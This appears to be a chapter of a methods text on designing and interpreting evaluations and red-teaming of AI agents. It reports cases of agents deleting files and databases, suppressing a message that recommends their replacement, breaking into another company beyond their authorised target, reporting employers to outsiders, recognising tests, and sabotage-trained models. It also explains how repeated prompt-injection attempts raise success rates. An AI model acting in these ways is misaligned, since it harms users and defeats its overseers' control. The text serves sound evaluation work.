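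The most common shortcut is to start from a standard set-up and change one factor at a time. With four factors and two changes to each, this takes nine set-ups, including the standard one. The tester learns what each change does by itself but never sees two changes together.

A pairwise covering design makes sure that every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of each other factor. With four factors of three levels, it also needs only nine set-ups:

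| Set-up | Permissions | History | Tools | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks every time | Short | All work | None |
| 2 | Asks every time | Long | Time-outs | One hour |
| 3 | Asks every time | Summarised | Cut-off results | Ten minutes |
| 4 | Asks once | Short | Time-outs | Ten minutes |
| 5 | Asks once | Long | Cut-off results | None |
| 6 | Asks once | Summarised | All work | One hour |
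| 7 | Never asks | Short | Cut-off results | One hour |
| 8 | Never asks | Long | All work | Ten minutes |
| 9 | Never asks | Summarised | Time-outs | None |

There are six ways to choose two of the four factors, and each choice has nine combinations of levels, which makes 54 pairs of levels. Each of the nine set-ups contains six pairs, and together they cover every pair exactly once. Changing one factor at a time covers only 30 pairs, because the standard set-up contains six and each of the other eight adds three.

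Suppose C deletes files only when it never has to ask for permission and is working from a summary of its history. If 10% of deployments never require permission, 20% use summaries, and the two are unrelated, both conditions will hold in 2% of deployments. A tester who changes one factor at a time will see no deletions because the two conditions never occur together. The pairwise design combines them in set-up 9, where C deletes files.

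The pairwise design misses the fault if C also needs a third condition, such as a tool that returns cut-off results. Set-ups 3, 7 and 9 each contain two of the three levels, but no set-up contains all three. The design includes 36 of the 108 possible triples, so it would catch about a third of such faults. Covering every triple takes 27 set-ups. No design helps if the trigger is something the tester never listed as a factor.

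Changing one factor at a time becomes useful once a set-up fails. The tester starts from set-up 9 and changes each factor in turn, which takes four more set-ups. Changing the permissions or the history will stop the deletions, but changing the tools or the time limit will not.

The tester also has to decide how many runs to give each set-up. A total of 500 runs allows about 55 different cases for each of the nine set-ups, or about six for each of the 81 combinations. Six runs are plenty to detect C, which fails every time. But if a combination raised the failure rate only to 10%, there would be a 53% chance of seeing no failures in six runs, while 55 runs would almost certainly include at least one.

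To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester has to weight each set-up by how common it is among customers. C fails in one of the nine set-ups, or 11%, but in only 2% of deployments, so an unweighted average overstates its failure rate in use.

### Drawing the conditions at random

If every run can have its own set-up, the tester can draw the level of each factor at random. Nine random draws would include a given pair of levels only 65% of the time, so a covering design is better when set-ups are expensive to build. Fifty draws would include the pair 99.7% of the time, and a given triple 85% of the time.

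Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, used random draws to study what makes models take actions that violate norms or people's intentions. They built 11 simulated environments at AISI. In one, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. They varied 12 factors with two to eight levels each, including whether the system prompt gave the model a goal, whether the model faced replacement, and the date. These factors have about 7.4 million combinations. The study made about 600,000 runs across 23 models and 11 environments, or roughly 2,400 for each model in each environment.

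Because the researchers tested so small a share of the combinations, they had to assume that each level of a factor multiplies the odds of the behaviour by a fixed number, whatever the levels of the other factors. They estimated these numbers with logistic regression. The odds are the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of its absence. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, so they count as equal effects. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and people's, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently.

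The assumption fails when one factor reverses the effect of another. If a warning about deletions halves the odds of a deletion when the history is short and doubles them when it is long, the regression would estimate an effect close to zero. A tester who suspects such a reversal can add an interaction term for the two factors, but estimating it takes more runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a problem in studying rare behaviour. Their first environments typically produced no cases, so they modified them until some appeared. A tester could similarly adjust a scenario in which the assistant faces replacement until the assistant deletes files, then remove the threat and see fewer deletions. Almost any change might have reduced the deletions, because the tester had chosen the scenario for its unusually high count. To reduce this problem, the researchers judged each modification on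 randomly drawn combinations of levels and randomly chosen models.

### Faults, interfaces and wording

Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency measure appeared earlier, tested 15 models, changing one kind of condition at a time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that call for web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, with an agent that changes bookings and issues refunds in an airline's database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

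Every agent did each task five times under standard conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then made three separate changes:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Faults.** Software interfered with tool calls with a probability of 0.2. Of the faults, 30% were time-outs, 25% server errors, 20% refusals because of too many requests, and 15% network failures. The remaining 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty results.
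- **Tool interfaces.** The tools returned the same information in another form. In one example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

For each change, they divided the agent's accuracy by its accuracy under standard conditions and capped the result at 1.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, as measured by a score that combines consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

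Most models scored close to 1 for faults and altered interfaces. Changes in wording made more difference. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage a misreading can do. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different search.

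They find it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but stumble over wording, but the high scores for faults may be partly due to how few faults the agents met. In the published procedure, the software injects a fault into a call with a probability of 0.2, then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault reaches the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls has a 35% chance of meeting at least one fault, compared with 99% if every injected fault got through. The paraphrases, by contrast, changed the instructions in every run.

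The mix of faults also matters. A time-out is easy to recognise, but a file assistant that receives a cut-off list of files to keep may treat it as complete and delete every other file. Incomplete and empty results made up 7% of the faults, or about one call in 680. A tester worried about deletions should make these faults much more common and set the harness to pass them to the assistant without retrying.

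The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They used two benchmarks with one harness for each, and their changes covered a small part of what agents meet in practice. Running the agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they are in normal use. The cap at 1 also biases scores slightly downward, because an agent that a change doesn't affect will sometimes do better or worse by chance, and the cap removes only the gains. The study compared each change separately with the standard conditions, so it can't detect a failure that requires both a fault and a careless request.

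The researchers also argue that their measures could have given warning of some well-known incidents. For the Replit agent that deleted a production database, they suggest checking whether the agent still obeyed the ban on deletion when it was reworded. This check would have worked only if the tester's environment resembled the one in which the agent failed, and it is much easier to choose the right conditions after the incident.

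Their practical advice does not depend on this claim. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement for evaluations and to add tests under varied conditions. The Australian government's *Statement 28* already requires agencies to test their AI systems with fault injection and under various loads.

### One model in two harnesses

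The harness can affect a result more than any of these changes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that agents must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with a "Standard" harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The same model scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (compaction).

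The amount of reasoning the model was set to do also differed between the two scores. Astra scored 62.7% at the "max" setting and 99.9% at "high".

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

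Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Anyone who varied only the effort would have concluded that it hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, where the scores span 3 points, and that it matters enormously with the Standard harness, where they span 45. (The model did better with no reasoning than with a little on the Standard harness. ARC Prize does not give the number of runs behind each score, so this could be luck.)

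Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness and 38.3% after OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction. The Standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra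 are consistent with this finding.

The two organisations disagree about which harness to use for comparing models. ARC Prize prefers one simple interface for every company's model, while OpenAI recommends the settings its customers use. An auditor judging a product should use the product's own harness. A harness that raises scores can also create new risks. For example, compaction summarises the conversation, and the safety researcher whose mail agent deleted her messages blamed such a summary.

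The best harness also depends on the model. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) report in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that line numbers in displayed files help most models, but xAI's Grok has trouble separating them from the text. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls made them more likely to check their assumptions. Given the same instruction, Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached 50. Using the same harness for every model without adjustment can therefore favour one company's models by accident.

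With a few such adjustments, though, the harness that Gupta and colleagues built matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. This suggests that careful harnesses can agree on standard coding tests, even though the two ARC Prize harnesses differ widely. Where harnesses disagree, the result measures the model and harness together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports results on one agent benchmark for each such combination. *InfraBench* records the exact versions of both and excludes services that may switch models without notice.

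### Memory, time and crashes

Agents that write and run programs need memory, processing power and time. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest killed a run as soon as it exceeded the resources the benchmark recommends for the task, and the loosest had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

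Fewer crashes explain only part of this gain. When the limit rose to three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but success did not change significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost 4, because agents could now use approaches that the tight limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of software, which used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Models that wrote the mathematics from scratch needed much less memory.

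The effect of loosening resource limits depends on the tasks. Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten runs each. Gupta and colleagues found a larger effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where removing the memory and time limits raised scores by roughly 5% to 10% across models.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and processing power, plus a higher limit at which the run ends. It advises setting the two so that scores at the guaranteed amount and at the limit differ by no more than chance would explain. Terminal-Bench used this method to choose the resources for version 4.0, which also gives every task eight hours. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until testers document and match their configurations.

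The tester must also decide which crashes count as failures. Suppose 58 of 1,000 runs crash and 60% of the other 942 succeed. The success rate is 60% if the crashed runs are excluded and 56.5% if they count as failures. Gupta and colleagues count every crash as a failure. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs faster, excludes runs that outside services interrupted but keeps those in which the agent ran out of memory. Excluding every crash would overstate the success rate of an agent that crashes mainly on tasks it can't do. In a safety test, the tester should inspect crashed runs however they are scored, because the agent may already have deleted files before the crash.

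Buchanan, Linderman and Re warn in *Benchmarks as Software* that even a fixed test environment can drift as the outside software it depends on changes. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting the tasks raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents.

Terminal-Bench has a rule for when such changes make old results out of date. If the agent's environment changes, including its resources, testers must run the tasks again. If only the grading changes, they can regrade the stored runs. If only the documentation changes, the old results remain valid.

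### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. It can hide a failure just as C's missing condition does. If an assistant is careless only when it believes the job is real, no test that it recognises will reveal the carelessness.

Testers can't randomly assign whether a model believes it is being tested, as they can with a time limit. They can only change the signs of a test, such as a folder called "test_data" or suspiciously tidy company records, and the model may still recognise that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that some awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet. A model given such a job therefore has good reason to suspect a test.

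That study measures how recognisable its tests are by comparing them with records of AISI's own everyday use of a coding agent. A model gets two records from different sets and picks the one more likely to come from an evaluation. If the tests looked just like real use, the model would be right about half the time. A model that can tell the difference when asked doesn't necessarily consider the question during an ordinary job.

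Asking a model during a test whether it is being tested changes the conditions. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether models would help to cover up fraud and violent crime. A follow-up repeated the test ten times for each of four models, this time also asking the model whether this was an evaluation or real use. GPT-5.2 called it an evaluation seven times and was unsure three times. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently recognised an evaluation, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 refused to engage nine times out of ten. The transcripts showed that models had taken the added question as a sign of a test, so these figures don't measure how often they suspected one in the original experiment. The figures are also imprecise because each model had only ten runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for seven out of ten is 35% to 93%.

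Testers can instead read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, though this finds only what the model writes down. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a grader that scores these remarks from 1 to 7 and is told to include hedged ones and to prefer false alarms to misses.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that stated awareness had little effect on the benchmark behaviour of freely available reasoning models, partly by inserting text into the models' reasoning and observing what they did next. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models which mentioned being tested tended to behave more safely, and that awareness caused one model, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more requests on the FORTRESS benchmark. In a third experiment, models trained on documents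 about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning a test. A tester who finds no mention of a test therefore can't conclude that awareness played no part.

Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is unreliable, because strange or dangerous jobs may cause both suspicion and caution. Randomising the signs of a test avoids this problem. Suppose that removing the obvious signs lowers the share of runs in which the model suspects a test from 70% to 50%, and the deletion rate rises from 1% to 2%. If the signs affect deletions only through suspicion, and deletions rise in proportion to the fall in suspicion, removing the remaining 50 points of suspicion would add another 2.5 points, bringing the deletion rate to 4.5%.

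This estimate depends on measuring suspicion correctly, which the training experiment shows is difficult. It also requires many runs. Detecting the difference between 1% and 2% with 80% probability takes about 2,400 runs at each level, so the total is nearly ten times what a 500-run engagement allows.

### Copies and live systems

Testing an AI on real jobs in live systems would remove many of the signs that it is being tested. It would also include conditions nobody thought to list, such as the folder links that led a coding agent to delete the wrong files. But mistakes could do real damage, such as deleting a customer's files.

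A test can also harm people who didn't agree to take part. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation the month before. OpenAI has since built an evaluation that draws on this incident and tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Ordinary users have those safeguards on, so the 48% doesn't describe the model as they use it. Astra's result could mean that it respects limits or that it recognised the test.

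For a file assistant, a sealed copy of a customer's folders is a reasonable compromise. It keeps the real names, sizes and links, and the tester can restore it after every run. But sealing the copy changes the conditions, because web requests fail and passwords for outside services don't work. The tester could follow up with a few dozen runs on the live system, with backups and a person who approves each deletion. Those runs would test C only at the "asks every time" level of the permissions factor, so they would miss a failure that occurs only when C never has to ask. The harness could instead report each deletion as done and leave the file in place, but the assistant might then list the folder and find the file still there.

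## Searching for failures on purpose

Assistant D deletes files only when given inputs that someone has searched for, so a tester could vary cases and conditions for years without seeing it fail. Adversarial probing means choosing inputs or conditions to make the system fail, usually based on its earlier responses. Many practitioners call it red teaming, after military exercises in which one team plays the enemy.

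In adversarial probing, testers look for the worst the system can do instead of sampling its behaviour at random, so the share of probes that succeed doesn't measure how often the system fails in use. OpenAI, for example, trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Instructions hidden in material the model read, such as emails and web pages, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. TechRepublic notes that these figures are not the probability of a breach in real use. Most users never send such attacks, and a determined attacker may send more effective ones.

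### How feedback narrows the search

In the earlier fuzzing example, random guesses had practically no chance of finding the five words, from a list of 10,000, that make D delete files. But suppose D starts to mention deletions in its written reasoning once the first word is right, and mentions them more with each further correct word. The tester can then try every word in the first position, keep the one that makes D mention deletions, and repeat the search for each remaining position. This takes at most 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 attempts.

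If D doesn't react until all five words are in place, the tester can't tell from its responses which guess was closest, and the search is no better than guessing. Probing therefore works best on faults where a near miss also produces some reaction. It also depends on what the tester can see, since someone who reads only D's final answers may miss a reaction visible in its reasoning.

### Propose, run, score, revise

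Human testers and automated tools use the same loop. They propose an input, run the system on it, score how close the result came to the failure, and revise the input based on the score. For example, a tester might suspect that a file assistant becomes careless when the disk is almost full. In the first run, the assistant lists old files as candidates for deletion but does not delete them. The tester treats this as a near miss and adds an urgent deadline to the next run.

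Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool of the same name that automates most of this loop. A person writes a seed instruction that briefly describes a scenario and what to look for. A language model called the auditor then sets up the scenario, plays the user and makes up any tool results. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A second model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. The person reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the seed instructions.

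In a first trial, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, so each model under test took part in 555 conversations and received 2,775 sets of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results. Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many seeds aren't designed to draw out the behaviour being scored. If ten of the 111 seeds gave an assistant the chance to delete files, and it did so in five, its deletion rate would be 5/111, or 4.5%. Adding 70 seeds about other subjects would reduce the rate to 2.8%, although the assistant hadn't changed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) did add 70 seeds, and calls the share of seeds that could draw out a given behaviour "largely arbitrary".

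Petri is better at producing hypotheses. While reading transcripts, its developers noticed that models sometimes reported their simulated employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. They listed four factors that might explain this and varied them in controlled comparisons. Models were less likely to report wrongdoing when the company's leaders appeared uninvolved. Sinister hints in the documents had a measurable effect on only two models, though the developers had expected them to matter generally. Some models reported companies for harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the ocean.

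Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a companion tool for measuring one behaviour that the researcher has already chosen. It works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model studies the researcher's description of the behaviour and any examples.
2. **Ideation.** It invents scenarios that might draw the behaviour out.
3. **Rollout.** It plays through each scenario with the system under test.
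4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues measured it for four behaviours in 16 models, using three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of behaviour and model.

This rate still doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the scenarios are designed to provoke it. Each conversation also continues until the behaviour appears or the turns run out, so a higher turn limit gives the system more opportunities to fail. When the researchers ran each of 50 scenarios five times, those with very high or very low average scores gave consistent results, while those in the middle varied widely. This is partly because an average near either end of the scale leaves little room for variation.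 Even so, a single run of a scenario with a middling average is a poor guide to the next run.

A weak searcher can also produce low scores. Early versions of Petri's auditor sometimes gave up after one refusal and sometimes badgered the model until it misbehaved. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it mistook itself for the model under test in about a tenth of conversations. In one of Bloom's trials, GPT-5 raised the score for a planted trait by only 1 point, compared with about 6 for other models in the same role. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) describes a related problem when a model attacks itself. The model can explain accurately why an attack failed but refuses to write a better one, so it may appear robust because its search was weak.

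Making a search more realistic can also weaken it. Petri 2.0 rewrote many seeds and added a filter for implausible moves by the auditor. Among Claude models, the two changes together led to a median 47% drop in signs that the model suspected a test. But the changes also placed opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation, among more mundane material, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misbehaviour after such a change may only mean that fewer models noticed the opportunity.

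Anthropic has an interest in how its own models score. It has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and says the move will help keep the tool independent of any AI company. Petri's third version can also test a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it runs with in real use.

### A 2% chance, taken 25 times

Because a model's responses vary, an attacker who fails once may succeed by sending the same input again. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

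The attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals the attacker achieves, where a goal is one particular failure, such as deleting a certain folder. The two shares can be very different if attackers get several attempts at each goal, so the figure means little without the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success. The share of goals achieved within *k* attempts is calculated in the same way as pass@k, except that a success is a harmful outcome.

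A success rate for one attempt is not enough to predict the rate for 25 attempts. The table shows three systems for which 2% of single attempts succeed on average.

| System | 1 attempt | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt has a 2% chance for every goal | 2% | 40% | 87% |
| Each attempt has a 20% chance for a tenth of goals, and none for the rest | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Attempts always succeed for 2% of goals, and never for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

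The US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early measurement of this effect in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* studied agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads data containing an attacker's instructions and carries them out. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

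If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The actual success rate was lower, which suggests that some combinations of attack and task hardly ever worked, however often CAISI repeated them.

Later models resist single attempts much better, but repeated attempts still succeed far more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a test by the security company Gray Swan, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for two later models. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. The right-hand column shows what the rate would have been if every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed.

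| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rate is always below the calculated one, most likely because some goals are much harder to achieve than others. The gap is small for 10 or 15 attempts and large for 100 or more, because by then attackers have already achieved most of the easier goals. The tests differed, so the table can't be used to rank the models, except for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which faced the same test. On that test, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time.

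Repeating a request can be enough to find a failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent a model 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without disguising them. By a manual count, the model complied at least once with about 42% of the requests.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that randomness affects test results even when it doesn't change the average success rate. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at a range of temperatures. The average success rate for one response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

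The relevant number of attempts depends on the attacker's situation. If a monitoring system locks the attacker out after three failures, a 2% chance of success per attempt gives only about a 6% chance overall. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may get a new attempt whenever an agent visits.

The number of attempts also affects how testers should average their results. Suppose they achieve one goal in 8 of 10 attempts, then fail at a harder goal in all 90 attempts. Pooling the attempts gives a success rate of 8%, while averaging the two goals' rates gives 40%. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, distinguishes these two measures. It also counts a series of attempts as a single trial if each builds on the last, because the attempts are not independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the test and reporting results for all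 of them, so that testers can't pick the most convenient number afterwards.

### Failures that were only bad luck

Assistant A deletes files in 2% of runs, whatever the input. If a tester tries 1,000 prompts once each, about 20 will lead to a deletion. The tester may look for features these 20 share and find some, since any 20 prompts have something in common. But the tester selected these prompts because they happened to lead to a deletion, and the other 980 were just as likely to.

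The tester can expose the mistake by running each of the 20 prompts five more times. A will delete files in about two of the 100 new runs, and there is only a 7% chance that at least one of the prompts will lead to two or more deletions. If a prompt truly made A delete files 80% of the time, there would be a 99% chance of at least two deletions in its five runs.

The original run should not count towards the new rate, because it would give every prompt at least one deletion in six runs, or 17%, even if the five new runs had none. Repeating every prompt from the beginning doesn't remove the problem. If the tester runs 100 prompts on A ten times each and reports the worst, there is an 80% chance that the worst prompt's observed rate will be 20% or more, at least ten times its true rate. Only new runs of that prompt, made after it is selected, give an unbiased figure.

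*The Great Pretender* (2026) suggests a stricter check, counting an attack as successful only if it works on every rerun. This is reasonable for showing that an attack is reliable, but it would exclude nearly all of A's deletions, even though users still lose their files.

Luck also misdirects the search. If an input makes A delete a file during the first few attempts, the tester may spend the rest of the engagement on variations of it. *CART* (2026), which describes an automated system of this kind, acknowledges that an early success can steer the search towards similar strategies, and that this affects its statistics on which strategies work best. Testers can just as easily abandon a useful prompt too soon. If a prompt causes a deletion in 30% of runs, a tester who drops every prompt that doesn't cause one on its first run will miss 70% of prompts like it. Running each prompt three times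 before dropping it would reduce that loss to 34%.

An attack may also work only on the cases the tester used to develop it. CAISI guarded against this in its hijacking study by developing new attacks on a random subset of tasks and measuring their success on the remaining tasks.

A search for high scores will also collect the judge's mistakes, so testers need to confirm the failures they find. *AdversaBench* (2026) uses a panel of three judges, with a fourth to settle disagreements, but warns that agreement among judges can mean very little when almost every candidate is a failure. If two judges each label 95% of transcripts as failures at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). *AdversaBench* therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance and would be zero for these two judges.

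Many confirmed failures may be repeats of the same one. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment that compared two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with new attacks on 40 tasks chosen as weak spots. Under the most successful attack on each, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other failed on 11. With only 40 tasks, chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in ten, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. An auditor who reports "7,132 successful attacks" should also estimate how many different faults they represent.

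### When a skilled team finds nothing

Suppose a team of experts spends two weeks trying to make a file assistant delete files without permission, and fails. The client would like to conclude that the assistant is robust. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. A skilled team tried to make the assistant delete files and did not succeed.
2. The team had at least the time, access and skill of the attackers the assistant will face.
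3. If the assistant had a serious weakness, such a team would probably have found it.
4. So the assistant probably has no serious weakness.
5. It will therefore withstand attackers in use.

The second premise is often false because attackers can make more attempts at a given goal. A team with 500 runs and 50 goals can try each goal ten times. If each attempt at a goal has a 2% chance of succeeding, there is an 82% chance that all ten fail, but an attacker interested only in that goal could spend all 500 attempts on it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, found that the time allowed in published exercises ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

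Results depend just as much on the environment tested. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while the same kind of attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts when the model used a graphical interface. A team that tested only the coding environment would have found no failures. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but Anthropic claims this near-immunity for its own software, so someone who builds a different browser agent on the same model can't assume the result carries over.

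The third premise depends on the team's skill at finding this kind of weakness. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate how strongly a failed search supports the claim that a system is safe. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the search succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is acceptably safe by (1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁).

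With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, the factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so someone who started out 50% confident that the system is safe should now be 90% confident. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.85, the factor is 1.5, and confidence rises to 60%. If the search succeeds equally often against both kinds of system, its failure is no evidence either way. All three searches break 90% of unsafe systems, which is why Kaur argues that a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a search a good test.

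These probabilities are hard to know, but testers can estimate them by planting faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditing agent examine five models, three of which had learned in training to sabotage Anthropic. The person and agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag the two harmless models. With only three saboteurs, the exact 95% interval for the detection rate is 29% to 100%. The saboteurs also had not learned to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence about detecting faults like D's.

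Bloom's developers planted ten unusual traits and could distinguish the altered model from the original for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, because the original model promoted itself just as much (in Kaur's terms, *q*₀ was as high as *q*₁).

The step from the fourth statement to the fifth assumes that attackers won't adapt. When CAISI began its study, the strongest earlier attack succeeded against the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with testers from the UK's AI Security Institute to develop attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Attacks developed in one simulated workplace also worked in three other settings. A report written before this work could truthfully have described the model as robust to all known attacks.

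Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that real attackers also have limits, and that a search that reliably finds planted faults does provide evidence. This supports the narrower conclusion that attackers with similar resources would probably not find weaknesses of the kinds the team can detect. Quantifying the remaining risk requires the statistics of rare events, which the next section covers.

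### Comparing the attack results of two systems

Articles in TechRepublic and Schneier on Security give three attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.05% for direct attacks by GPT-Red, 3.77% in OpenAI's tests with hidden instructions, and 20.0% for up to 15 attempts in Gray Swan's tests. If another company reported a 2% rate for its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol could look better or worse depending on which of the three rates was used for comparison.

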